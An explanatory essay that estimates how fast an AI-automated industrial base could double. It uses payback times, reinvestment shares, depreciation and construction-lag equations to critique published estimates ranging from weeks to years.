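# How Fast Could an Automated Industrial Base Double? What Plant Construction Times Imply

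## What it means for an industrial base to double

An industrial base is the stock of mines, smelters, power plants, factories and machines that an economy uses to make physical goods. It doubles when that stock and its output become twice as large. This currently takes a few decades in the United States. Several researchers who study the effects of advanced artificial intelligence think it could take a year or less once machines can do all the work, because industry could then use most of its output to build more industry. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the institute Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call this process an industrial explosion.

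The speed of doubling matters because an early starter's lead compounds. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including production of weapons.

### A set of machines that can make everything in the set

A self-reproducing industrial base is a group of plants and machines that supply all of one another's inputs, so that together they can make more of everything in the group. No single robot in it builds a copy of itself. A robot arm contains steel, copper wire, motors and chips. The steel comes from a mill that needs ore, electricity and rolling equipment. The rolling equipment comes from a machine shop that needs steel, and the power plant that supplies both the mill and the shop needs products from each of them. The chain of inputs eventually leads back to plants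 already in it.

The idea is older than the current interest in AI. After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine that floats in a sea of spare parts, picks out the ones it needs and joins them into a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study, noted that the weak point of this scheme is that the machine is given fairly sophisticated parts. The report uses "closure" for the harder requirement that a system make all its own materials and parts and do all its own assembly.

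The NASA team designed a lunar factory to try to meet that requirement (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). Mining robots dig up lunar soil, a chemical sector extracts the elements, a fabrication sector turns them into parts and electronics, an assembly sector builds machines from the parts, and a roof of solar cells powers the factory. Earlier designs made 90 to 96% of their materials on site. The NASA team aimed for 100%, and set aside 7 tons of its 100-ton starting "seed" for a chip-making plant. The team assumed that the seed would take one year to copy itself, partly because similar figures had appeared in earlier studies, and did not derive the number.

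Robots that make robots fall well short of closure. Freitas and Zachary (1981) reported that the Japanese firm Fanuc planned a plant in which industrial robots would build other industrial robots, supervised by about 100 people. Such a plant would automate one step of production. It would still buy its steel, chips and electricity, and in the long run it could grow no faster than the industries that supply them.

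*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Carl Feynman, 2024) claims that "the smallest technological system capable of physical self-reproduction is the entire economy." The miniature robotic machine shop it proposes avoids this requirement by taking in steel castings and electronics from outside. The claim is a little too strong, as a reader of the essay objected, since an economy without pianos or piano teachers would reproduce just as well. A self-reproducing industrial base needs only the industries that contribute, directly or through suppliers, to making more of that base. These include a great deal of heavy industry but exclude most of what people buy.

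### Growth rate and doubling time

If a stock of capital K grows at a steady rate g, its size after t years is K multiplied by e^(gt). It has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, which gives

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

A growth rate of 0.69 a year means doubling in one year. The rate is less than 1 because growth compounds within the year, so capital added in January is already helping to make more capital by June.

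Ten doublings multiply a stock by about a thousand. This arithmetic underlies the claim that the lunar seed, which starts with a 1.7-megawatt power supply, would amount to a 2-gigawatt power station after ten years.

For comparison, economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias essay *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the world economy's current doubling time at fifteen years, or a growth rate of a little under 0.05 a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, calls growth explosive in years when gross world product exceeds its previous peak by at least 30%. At 30% a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years, so even the slower estimates of how fast an automated industry could grow exceed that threshold.

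### Why the measure is physical output

The review's threshold refers to gross world product, the worldwide sum of GDP, which adds goods together at their prices. This works reasonably well when prices change slowly. But if steel output doubles while the price of steel halves, mills earn the same revenue from twice as much steel. Statisticians correct for this by valuing goods at the prices of a base year, but measured growth then depends on which year they choose, and the choice matters more as relative prices change more.

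Binder does not try to convert the results into GDP, because machines that make machines would make goods steadily cheaper, and Binder expects prices to change greatly as a result. Physical output is also closer to what people want to know. How many drones or houses a country can build depends on tonnes of material, kilowatt-hours and machine-hours.

Tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity cannot be added together, so measuring the total size of an industrial base requires weighting its outputs. When every industry grows at the same rate, steel, electricity and robots all double together, and any weighting gives the same doubling time. But if robot output doubles in months while power supply takes years, the doubling time of the whole economy depends on the weights chosen.

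An industrial base can double without doubling the standard of living, because the economy that grows fastest makes mainly machinery, materials, energy and factories. What people receive depends on how much of that capacity its owners use to make consumer goods.

### Why industry does not grow this way now

Factories can already make the contents of more factories. Hanson asserts that they could usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, while the number of workers grows much more slowly. The essay gives no calculation for that range, but its argument depends only on the difference in growth rates. A country that doubled its factories next year would have nobody to staff the new ones, because it could not increase its workforce that quickly.

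Economists describe the alternative with an AK model, named after the equation Y = AK, in which output Y rises in proportion to capital K and A is a constant. The equation has no term for workers because machines have replaced them and count as capital. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at a rate of sA − δ per year.

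Binder estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces today, and that most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out capital. Binder attributes this low reinvestment share to a shortage of workers. With a fixed workforce, extra factories would stand idle, so few people pay for them, and the economy produces plenty of consumer goods and services but rather little machinery. Saving more would therefore not cure slow growth. If production no longer needed workers, reinvestment would be worth much more than it is now.

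### The premise of full automation

Every estimate of a doubling time of a year or less assumes, rather than demonstrates, that AI and robots can do all the work needed to run and enlarge the industrial base. Binder, whose essay appeared in August 2026, writes that current systems are "not close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of four longer essays in which Binder sets out the calculations, argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation will not happen. They may be right, but whether it happens is a question about technology that the economics does not settle.

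The physical half of the premise arguably follows from the cognitive half. An AI that could do every job a person can do remotely would have to master spatial reasoning and real-time control, which are the skills needed to control a robot. People have used remote manipulators since the late 1940s to handle radioactive material, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery, so machines can evidently do skilled work under competent control. This seems fairly persuasive evidence that robots could do the work, but weaker evidence about how soon they could do it reliably and in large numbers. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical tasks to be automated later than cognitive ones, in part because data on physical work is expensive to gather.

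The word "all" also matters. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. When they hold the set of automated tasks fixed, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do. On this view, an industry in which robots did 95% of the work might soon be limited by how fast people could do the rest.

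Binder replies that there would be many of those people. If humans had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold, or a little more than four doublings, before labour ran short again. This is a good reply if most people can learn the remaining task, but a weaker one if the task needs a rare skill. In either case, it postpones the limit without removing it. The premise is easier to meet because it covers only the work that industrial growth requires. Whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters doesn't affect how fast steel mills and machine shops can multiply.

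Among economists who accept the premise, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, without automating research, would be enough to raise the growth rate dramatically. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cautions against high confidence, partly because the models must be applied far outside observed conditions. The same limitation applies to all the figures that follow.

### Three stages

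Davidson and Hadshar describe how an economy might move from today's arrangement to full automation and beyond. In their first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. The AI advises each worker from moment to moment and reorganises whole factories based on what it learns. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold, because workers would be twice as productive, firms would be three times as well run, and the number of manual workers would double as office staff moved into manual jobs.

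That figure looks high for heavy industry. Multiplying the factors assumes that they do not overlap, but part of what makes a firm well run is that its workers already perform well. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that American utilities effectively run for 140 of the 168 hours in a week, so better operators have little room to get ten times as much out of the same equipment. Whatever its size, the gain comes only once, because human workers have limits.

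The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Robots build the factories that build robots, so it starts to make sense to speak of a doubling time for industry as a whole. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures, and build them faster because small things take less time to make. Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough. Its main text puts the first robot doublings on the order of a year, but the supporting appendix concludes with "a few years".

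### The range of answers, and the puzzle

Binder also estimates about a year for an economy that keeps today's production methods and reinvests everything. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates four to eight months if industry can choose the best methods that exist or once existed. The estimates of weeks or days have weaker support. Hanson thinks a doubling every month or so is plausible, based on growth theory and the pattern of past accelerations. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates weeks, but only for a redesigned solar power system. Feynman's figure of five weeks is for a small machine shop that gets its steel and electronics from elsewhere. Davidson and Hadshar's "days or weeks" is an upper limit on the eventual speed, which they infer from how fast fruit flies and rats breed.

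All of these seem hard to reconcile with the fact that most factories take one to two years to build. In an industry that doubled every six months, a plant that took eighteen months to build would open into an industry eight times as large as the one that had ordered it. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a serious obstacle. They reason that for robots to double in five months, builders would have to put up new factories in weeks, which would be very costly and might be impossible without new technology. Their reasoning assumes that the doubling time cannot be shorter than the time it takes to build a factory. Whether that is true depends on how long existing plants need to produce everything that goes into a new plant, and on how that time combines with construction time.

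## How long capital takes to produce its own replacement

The payback time P of a set of capital goods is how long the set takes to produce its own replacement, counting all inputs. If $100 million worth of mines, mills and machine shops can produce $50 million worth of new ones each year, P is two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* applies the same idea to single industries. For example, the payback time of steelmaking is how long steelworks take to make all the steel needed to replace them, including the steel their suppliers use up in the process.

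### Why capital doubles in less than one payback time

Suppose for now that new plants start work the moment someone pays for them, that nothing wears out, and that owners reinvest everything. A stock of capital K then produces K/P of new capital each year, so

growth rate g = 1/P, and doubling time = 0.693 × P.

The doubling time is shorter than P because of compounding. If P is one year and owners put new machines to work every quarter, the stock grows by 25% each quarter and ends the year at 2.44 times its starting size. With monthly additions, it ends the year at 2.61 times its starting size. With continuous additions, it doubles in a little over eight months and ends the year at 2.72 times its starting size.

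### What American factories produce in a year

Davidson and Hadshar give most weight to an estimate that divides US manufacturing's physical capital by its yearly value added, which is the value of what factories make minus the materials and services they buy. In 2022 the capital was $5.4 trillion and the value added was $2.6 trillion, which gives a P of about 2.1 years. (They print both figures in billions but must mean trillions. The ratio is the same.) Under the assumptions above, the capital stock would double in 1.4 years.

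Davidson and Hadshar use the two years itself as the doubling time, which makes their figure 44% too long before any other correction. Their summary table also inverts the ratio, dividing value added by capital, which gives a growth rate of 0.48 a year instead of a length of time. The table inverts their robot estimate in the same way. The worked examples in their text use the correct ratios, so the inversion doesn't affect their conclusions.

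Value added includes wages, which Davidson and Hadshar put at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If half of the $2.6 trillion still went to workers who spent it on consumption, P would double to about four years. In an automated industry, robots and computers would replace those workers and should cost much less. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about 10 cents' worth of robot bodies and 5 cents' worth of data centre. Replacing $1.3 trillion of wages would then add about $0.2 trillion to the $5.4 trillion of capital and lengthen P by less than a month. The data-centre figure is very uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the brain's processing power, whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, P would be about 2.8 years.

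The ratio also covers too little of the economy. Davidson and Hadshar, replying to a reader who thought it ignored raw materials, explain that the method measures how long a dollar of capital takes to create a dollar of value added, in mines as well as in factories. That is the right thing to measure, but their two figures are for manufacturing alone, and new factories also need power stations, mines and roads. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities to $27 trillion of private capital. Increasing manufacturing's capital by the same proportion would raise its P from 2.1 to 2.6 years. This adjustment is crude, and a calculation that follows the whole supply chain, as Binder's does, is a better guide.

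### Longer running hours

Davidson and Hadshar lower their estimated doubling time from two years to "1 year or less" by assuming that superhuman AI management would shorten it by a factor of two to four. They chose this factor by judgement, starting from the sixfold gain they expect from better workers and better-run firms and reducing it because new factories are hard to build quickly. That is an odd reason for the reduction, since construction speed doesn't affect how much a finished plant can produce.

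The effect of running plants for more hours is easier to estimate. If the same plant makes u times as much in a year, P falls to P/u. According to the Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)*, this US survey records shift patterns and plant hours per week, and the Defense Logistics Agency uses it to judge how well industry could meet demand in a national emergency.

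*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses these data to compute growth rates for an economy with free labour. After allowing for wear, these rates imply a payback time, P, of about 20 months at current utilisation and 16 months if machines never stood idle during existing shifts. P would fall to 14 months with wartime staffing around the clock and normal pauses for maintenance and cooling, and to just under nine months if every plant ran all 168 hours of the week. Longer hours could therefore speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 under realistic conditions and 2.3 at most. A fourfold gain would also require machines to work faster.

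Heavy industry may not achieve even these gains. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note objects that primary metal and chemical plants, and most mines, typically run day and night already. The reader estimates that light manufacturing plants run about 100 hours a week, a figure that came from an AI model, so those plants could add shifts. But a car factory that runs twice as long needs twice as much steel. If steelworks are already at full capacity, the extra steel has to come from new steelworks, or the factory has to redesign its products to use less.

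The size of this effect depends on how much of the capital is in plants that could run longer hours. Suppose half of all capital is in plants that already run continuously and the other half is in plants that could double their hours. The economy could then make the same output with three-quarters of the capital, so P would fall by a quarter rather than by half.

The objection also exposes a weakness in the mining data. The Census survey covers only manufacturing, so for mining *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* uses 46 hours a week, from statistics on employees' working hours. But a mine with four crews can run all 168 hours of the week while each miner works 42. The calculation therefore probably overstates how much more existing mines could produce, at least in the case where everything runs around the clock.

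### Wear and reinvestment

Since A in the AK model is output per unit of capital, or 1/P, a reinvestment share s and a yearly rate of wear δ give

g = s/P − δ.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives depreciation rates of 10 to 20% a year for equipment and 2 to 4% for structures. Structures make up about half of the capital in its model, so an average of 9% seems reasonable. For American manufacturing, with a P of 2.1 years and full reinvestment, this wear lowers the growth rate from 0.48 to 0.39 a year. The payback time net of wear is about 2.6 years, and the doubling time rises from 1.4 to 1.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar use P as the doubling time, which is within a few months of this figure because they leave out both compounding and wear, and the two omissions partly cancel.

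Running plants harder may also wear them out faster. Official depreciation rates depend on a machine's age, not its use. That is about right for buildings and pipelines, which weather and corrode even when idle, but equipment with moving parts wears roughly in proportion to its output. If all depreciation rose with output, the growth rate under wartime staffing would be 2.5 percentage points lower, at about 0.83 a year instead of 0.85. In the 168-hour case it would fall by 9 points, from 1.38 to 1.29. Both changes are small compared with the gain from the extra hours. In the other direction, official rates overstate physical wear because much of measured depreciation is obsolescence. A lathe loses resale value when a better one appears, even if it works as well as before.

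The reinvestment share matters much more. Davidson and Hadshar say in the discussion of their note that they implicitly assume 100% reinvestment, and that doublings would be five times slower at today's 20%. The slowdown is far greater once wear is included. A fifth of manufacturing's 0.48 is just under 0.10, and replacing worn-out capital takes 0.09 of that, which leaves growth of less than 1% a year. At 50% reinvestment, the doubling time would be about 4.6 years, more than two and a half times as long as with full reinvestment, because owners have to replace worn-out capital before they can add more.

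*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress, gives a simpler example that ignores wear. Automated factories could double their stock every two years if they used all their capacity to make more factories, but they use only 75%. The stock therefore grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about 2.5 years.

### How quickly a robot pays for itself

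Payback times are shortest when calculated for a single robot. Davidson and Hadshar start from an American manual labourer who earns about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot does six times as much work, because it works day and night (a factor of three) and is more productive than the average worker (a factor of two). Its work is then worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce, and at $100,000 a robot would pay for itself in five months.

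Binder calculates that a robot would earn back its cost in six weeks. The robot costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labour for all 8,760 hours of the year, which is worth about $260,000. Nearly all of the difference from the five months in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes from the robot's price, since a $100,000 robot would take about four and a half months to earn back its cost at Binder's rate. That paper assumes a robot does five times the work of a $50,000 employee and subtracts $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and other depreciation.

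| Estimate | Cost of the capital | Yearly output | Payback time P | 0.69 P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US factories (Davidson and Hadshar) | $5.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion | 25 months | 17 months |
| Robot (Davidson and Hadshar) | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| Robot (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | $100,000 | $225,000 | 5.3 months | 3.7 months |
| Robot (Binder) | $30,000 | $260,000 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |

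The robot figures are good evidence that people would want to buy robots, but poor evidence of how fast industry could grow, because they are based on valuing a robot's work at today's wages. Those wages are high because workers are scarce relative to the machines and buildings they use. If robots multiplied but factories did not, an extra robot would soon have little to do. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note similarly argues that land and capital would become very expensive as labour became cheap, because production needs all three.

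The number of robots could nevertheless grow very fast for a while. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that such a profitable business would attract heavy outside investment, so the stock of robots could grow faster than its own earnings would allow. Davidson and Hadshar mention solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, whose numbers have doubled about every two years. But the makers of these products could use existing steelworks and power stations, while an industrial base that has to double as a whole has no outside capacity to draw on.

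### Paying for the factory as well as the robot

A robot's price also leaves out most of the capital used to make it. The $100,000 includes a charge for the use of the factory, but if the manufacturer spreads the factory's cost over ten years, the prices of each year's robots include only a tenth of it. To build a second factory after one year, the industry has to pay for all of it out of one year's production. Davidson and Hadshar therefore multiply the factory charge by the ratio of the accounting life to the doubling time. For a ten-year life, the multiplier is 10 if the number of robots doubles every year, 5 if it doubles every two years, and 24 if it doubles every five months.

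They conclude that a two-year doubling time is affordable, because robots would produce six times as much in two years as in five months while the factory charge would be only five times higher. Two years is in fact 4.8 times as long as five months. On that figure the argument would narrowly fail if the factory charge were the entire price of the robot, but it isn't. Let f be the share of the old price that pays for factories. Over P years a robot does work worth 2.4P times its old price, and this has to cover the new price:

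2.4 P = (1 − f) + 10 f / P.

P is about 10 months if f is 10%, 13 months if f is 20%, and 19 months if f is 50%. Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to two years corresponds to an f of about 16% to 95%. They don't estimate f, which should include charges for the suppliers' plants as well as the robot maker's own. If labour makes up about half of costs, f is probably below 50%, and the lower half of their range looks more likely than the upper.

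P appears on both sides because, in steady growth, the industry adds a fraction 1/P to its stock of robots each year and has to enlarge its factories at the same rate. Davidson and Hadshar put the doubling time in both places, so their figure is actually a payback time. Without wear or construction delays, a P of 10 to 19 months means a doubling time of about 7 to 13 months.

They then halve the result, assuming that half the cost of building a robot is human cognitive labour, which AI would do almost for free. This seems too generous, because their factory estimate puts all labour, including manual work, at about half of costs. Also, with f at 20%, halving every cost would cut P by only about a third, from 13 months to about 9, because a shorter payback time increases the factory charge.

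Davidson and Hadshar's last reason for lengthening the original five months is the cost of building factories in weeks. They estimate that construction would need to be about 50 times faster. Factories usually take one to two years to build, so this would mean finishing one in one or two weeks, and it is not obvious why robots that double in five months would need that. In any case, the adjustment concerns construction time, which is not part of P. A factory that earns back its cost after a year of operation has the same payback time whether it took six months or two years to build.

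## How construction time slows growth

The steel, machinery and labor that go into an unfinished plant produce nothing until it opens, so construction time slows growth. People often go further and infer that if plants take two years to build, industry cannot double in under two years. Davidson and Hadshar rely on a version of this inference when they argue that robots could double every five months only if builders put up factories in weeks.

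### Why build time is not a minimum

The inference depends on four premises: plants take about two years to build, more output requires more plants, a plant adds nothing to output until it opens, and each existing plant has produced only one new plant by the time that plant opens.

The first three are roughly true. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (Fabbri, Faggian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of mathematical growth models, cites a sample of American firms that took about two years on average to install a facility. Running existing plants for longer hours raises output without new plants, but only once. Some plants can start up in sections, but many cannot.

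The fourth premise, which people rarely state, is false. The number of successors depends on the payback time P, which can be much shorter than the construction time. A steelworks can start supplying a second construction site before it has finished supplying the first.

Suppose each of 100 plants produces enough in six months to make one more plant, but a new plant takes two years to build. Over those two years, the 100 plants produce enough to make 400 more. If builders start all 400 at the beginning and supply them evenly throughout, the industry has 500 plants at the end. Fivefold growth in two years means doubling about every ten months, even though each plant takes two years to build.

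In this example, the stock grows by a factor of 1 + T/P during each build of duration T. It doubles if P equals T and more than doubles if P is shorter. If P were four years, the industry would grow by only 50% in two years and would take about 3.4 years to double. The doubling time can therefore be shorter or longer than the build duration, which makes the build duration a poor estimate of it.

Construction time limits growth most at the start of an expansion. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* treats construction as an initial delay, during which output cannot grow much faster than its current trend because the first new factories have not opened. This delay postpones fast growth but does not determine how fast output grows once new plants are opening continuously.

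### Generation time and number of offspring

Biologists keep the same two quantities apart. If individuals live for one generation of length T and each leaves R surviving offspring, the population multiplies by R every generation, and

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R.

The doubling time equals the generation time only when R is 2. An annual plant that leaves 100 surviving seedlings has a generation time of a year, but its numbers double every eight weeks on average.

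Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) apply this kind of model to machines in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*. They propose landing a small set of excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and robots on the Moon, where each generation of equipment would build the next. In their main cases, generations are two years apart and each set of equipment makes at most two new sets a year, or four per generation. They usually retire the old equipment at the end of its generation, so the industry can quadruple every two years. This is equivalent to doubling every year, which is half the generation time.

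The number of successors strongly affects growth in the model. If the equipment has solar power 40% of the time instead of 70%, it makes fewer parts in each two-year generation. The reduction is less than a factor of two, but it compounds over several generations and cuts net growth by more than a factor of ten.

Their model also has a physical version of P, which is the mass of the equipment divided by the mass of parts it makes per hour. The first set weighs about 7.7 tonnes and makes 4 kg of parts an hour. Running 70% of the time, it would make its own mass in just under four months. Its first successors would take longer because they would be made of poor alloys and weigh 2.5 times as much. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that the printing speed is a high estimate. It is three to five times that of the commercial printers they describe. At 0.1 kg an hour, each generation might need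 ten years to make the next.

A set that makes two new sets a year has a P of six months. If each new set started work on completion and the old ones kept running, the industry would double in a little over four months. If the old sets kept running but the new ones all waited until the end of each two-year generation to start work, doubling would take about ten months, as with the 100 plants. Most of the slowdown to a year therefore comes from waiting, and retiring old equipment adds only about two months.

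Metzger and colleagues extrapolate that energy use would triple every year after this initial phase, doubling in under eight months. If energy use rose in proportion to equipment and generations still lasted two years, each set of equipment would need nine successors. That is more than twice the number in the model, so the extrapolation looks optimistic unless generations become shorter.

### The lag equation

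In real industries, new plants open all the time rather than in synchronised generations, and they immediately start contributing to others. To find the growth rate in that case, suppose that every input starts to produce after the same construction lag L, measured from when it is committed to a plant. As before, assume also that nothing wears out and owners reinvest everything.

A stock of capital K still produces K/P of new capital each year, but the capital that enters service today comes from output L years ago, when the stock was smaller:

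dK/dt = K(t − L) / P.

In steady growth at rate g, the stock L years ago was e^(−gL) times its present size. This gives

g = (1/P) e^(−gL).

If P and L are both one year, g is 0.567 per year. Construction of the capital opening today began a year ago, when the economy was 57% of its present size, so growth is 57% as fast as it would be without a lag. The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given lag reduces growth by a larger fraction when the economy is growing faster.

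The equation can also be written as 1/g = P e^(gL). The industry therefore grows as fast as it would if plants opened instantly but capital cost e^(gL) times as much. In the one-year example this factor is 1.76, so growth is the same as with no construction delay and a payback time of 1.76 years.

The factor works like compound interest on money tied up in construction. Economists have used this kind of model since Kalecki introduced it in 1935, and Fabbri and colleagues describe a version that combines it with the AK model. They call the solution for g the "maximal attainable growth rate" because consuming any output would slow growth. They also interpret g as the economy's real interest rate.

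Solving the lag equation numerically gives the following doubling times in months:

| Payback time P | No lag | L = 6 months | L = 1 year | L = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16.6 | 20.4 | 23.6 | 29.3 |
| 1 year | 8.3 | 11.8 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| 6 months | 4.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 year (about 5 weeks) | 0.8 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 7.5 |

With a payback time P of one year and a construction lag L of two years, the industry doubles in 19.5 months, which is less than the lag. For the doubling time to equal L, the growth rate g must be 0.693/L. Then e^(−gL) is one half, so P is 0.5/g, or 0.72 L. If P is shorter than that, the industry doubles in less than one construction lag.

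An industry could in principle double every six months even if its plants took eighteen months to build, but its capital would have to be extremely productive. At any moment, seven-eighths of the capital that owners had paid for would still be under construction, and the remaining eighth would have to produce enough to sustain the growth. By the lag equation, that requires a payback time of less than five weeks.

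Reinvesting only a share s of output has the same effect in the equation as lengthening the payback time from P to P/s. An industry with a one-year payback that reinvests half its output therefore grows as fast as one with a two-year payback that reinvests all of its output.

Wear slows growth a little more, by an amount that depends on how it is modeled. If working capital wears out at 9% a year, and P and L are both one year, the doubling time rises from 14.7 to 16.3 months. Fabbri and colleagues instead subtract wear from the productivity of capital before applying the lag, which would give 15.6 months. If capital also deteriorated at the same rate during construction, the doubling time would be 17.4 months. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about P and L.

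### When payback matters most, and when the lag does

When L is short compared with P, e^(−gL) is close to 1 and the growth rate is close to 1/P. Halving the payback time then nearly doubles the growth rate, while faster construction raises it only slightly.

When L is long compared with P, improving the payback time helps much less. Taking logarithms of the lag equation gives

g = [ln(L/P) − ln(gL)] / L.

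The payback time P now appears only inside a logarithm. With a one-year lag, the doubling time is 14.7 months when P is one year, 4.8 months when P is a tenth of a year, 2.5 months when it is a hundredth, and 1.6 months when it is a thousandth. Cutting the payback time a thousandfold would thus make growth only about nine times as fast.

By the same equation, cutting the payback time P by 1% raises the growth rate by about 1/(1 + gL) per cent, while cutting the lag L by 1% raises it by about gL/(1 + gL) per cent. With P and L both at one year, a 10% cut in P raises the growth rate by roughly 6%, and a 10% cut in L raises it by a little under 4%. If P is a tenth of a year and L is still one year, the cut in P raises the growth rate by a little under 4% and the cut in L by roughly 6%. Equal percentage cuts in P and L have the same effect when gL is 1, which happens when P is about 0.37 L.

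*An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (Mercure, 2013) derives the same kind of equation from demography. Demographers calculate a population's growth rate from the ages at which its members reproduce, giving less weight to later births because the population will be larger by then. In Mercure's model, firms reinvest income from sales in production capital, which yields nothing during a delay b₀ and then produces steadily until it wears out. The reinvestment rate times the productivity of capital corresponds to 1/P, and b₀ to L.

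Mercure identifies two limiting cases. If firms can install capital quickly, as with vehicles and small electronics, the reinvestment rate determines how fast capacity grows. If installation takes a long time, as with power plants, the installation delay determines it. Capacity then grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) over each delay period, so it doubles in 0.69 times the delay.

The second rule is an approximation that Mercure derives by ignoring wear and expanding the equation around gL = 1. It is exact only at that point, where P = 0.37 L. Growing by a factor of e takes 1.76 lags if P equals L, but only 0.45 of a lag if P is a twentieth of L. The rule is therefore a good guide to the size of the effect, but the growth rate still depends on payback even when delays are long.

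Mercure also describes a third case, in which the delay is much longer than the payback time and expansion stalls because the firm struggles with its cash flow. That may happen to a firm that runs out of money, but it does not follow from the equation, in which a shorter payback time always speeds up growth for a given delay, even if only slightly.

Both limits assume that buyers take everything the industry can make. Mercure expects this to be rare, with rapid wartime expansion as a possible exception. An industrial base that used most of its output to expand would also meet this condition, because its main buyer would be its own construction programme.

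### Plants that absorb inputs gradually

In the lag equation, every input waits the same length of time. In practice, builders pour the foundations early and install much of the machinery late. If they commit inputs evenly over a build of length T, the first input waits for all of T and the last for almost no time. The average wait is T/2, so a two-year build has a construction lag of about one year.

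For a plant that opens all at once at the end of such a build, the growth rate has an exact solution:

g = ln(1 + T/P) / T.

This matches the result for the 100 plants, where the stock multiplied by 1 + T/P in each build. With a payback time of one year and a two-year build, the doubling time is 15.1 months. Using the average wait of one year in the lag equation gives 14.7 months, which is close enough for most purposes. The error is larger when growth is faster, because the cost factor e^(gL) rises more steeply for the inputs that wait longest. With a payback time of 0.1 year and the same two-year build, the exact doubling time is 5.5 months, while using the average wait gives 4.8 months.

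Growth is faster if a plant can open in sections. A solar farm, for instance, can connect one block of panels while builders install the next. Suppose that the inputs committed at any moment enter service evenly over the following T years. Then

g = (1/P) × (1 − e^(−gT)) / (gT).

At high growth rates, e^(−gT) is close to zero and g approaches the square root of 1/(PT). Cutting the payback time P to a hundredth of its value then makes growth about ten times as fast, because the sections that open first can immediately help to build others. With a fixed one-year lag, cutting P from 0.1 year to 0.001 year would only triple the growth rate.

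Commissioning, the testing and adjustment of a finished plant until it produces reliably, reduces this advantage. If every section needs three months of commissioning before it can produce, every input takes at least that long to yield any output. Once growth is fast enough for those three months to matter, further improvements in payback again speed up growth only logarithmically.

The following doubling times, calculated from these equations, are for a payback time of 0.1 year and a one-year build:

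| How inputs enter service | No commissioning | Three months' commissioning |
|---|---|---|
| All committed at the start; plant opens at the end | 4.8 months | 5.5 months |
| Committed evenly; plant opens at the end | 3.5 months | 4.2 months |
| Committed inputs enter service evenly over the next year | 2.7 months | 3.7 months |

The same build time can therefore lead to quite different growth rates. Delivering expensive equipment shortly before it is needed shortens the construction lag, L, even if the opening date stays the same. An equipment maker's order backlog may postpone a project, but it lengthens L only if the buyer's resources are tied up while the order waits.

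An appendix to *Explosive growth from AI automation* models delays that are more gradual still. In it, investment that becomes effective today is a moving average of past commitments, in which recent commitments count most. If η is the rate at which effective investment catches up with new commitments, the average delay is 1/η, and the growth rate is

g = (η/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4As/η)).

A and s have the same meanings as in the AK model, so their product is 1/P when owners reinvest everything. If the average delay equals the payback time, growth in the gradual model falls to 62% of its rate without a delay, compared with 57% under a fixed lag of the same length. The gap is wider for long delays. When the average delay is ten times the payback time, growth falls to 27% of its original rate in the gradual model and 17% under the fixed lag. The gradual model lets some investment produce almost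 immediately, as in the plant that opens in sections, so it suits a large stock of computers better than a power station.

The appendix takes A to be two-thirds a year and concludes that delays have little effect unless the average delay, 1/η, is much longer than 18 months. It suggests that a delay of a few years is most likely, but treats the resulting slowdown as negligible compared with the uncertainty in A and s. Ignoring the slowdown is reasonable for the review's question of whether growth could exceed 30% a year, because with full reinvestment and an average delay of three years, the formula gives a continuous growth rate of 0.33 a year, or about 40% annual growth.

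But the same delay halves the growth rate, lengthening the doubling time from about 12 to 25 months. Even an average delay of 18 months lengthens it to 20 months. Estimates of how fast an industrial base could double should therefore include construction delays, even if they do not determine whether growth counts as explosive.

### What a five-month doubling would need

The lag equation can test the claim about five-month doublings. Doubling every five months means a growth rate of 1.66 a year. With a construction lag of one year, the capital opening today was committed when the stock was about 19% of its present size. Five-month doublings would still be compatible with this lag, but the payback time P would have to be 0.114 year, or about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar do not make this calculation.

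The six weeks would have to cover the full system, from the robot factories back to the power stations and mines, but Binder's six-week payback covers only a single robot.

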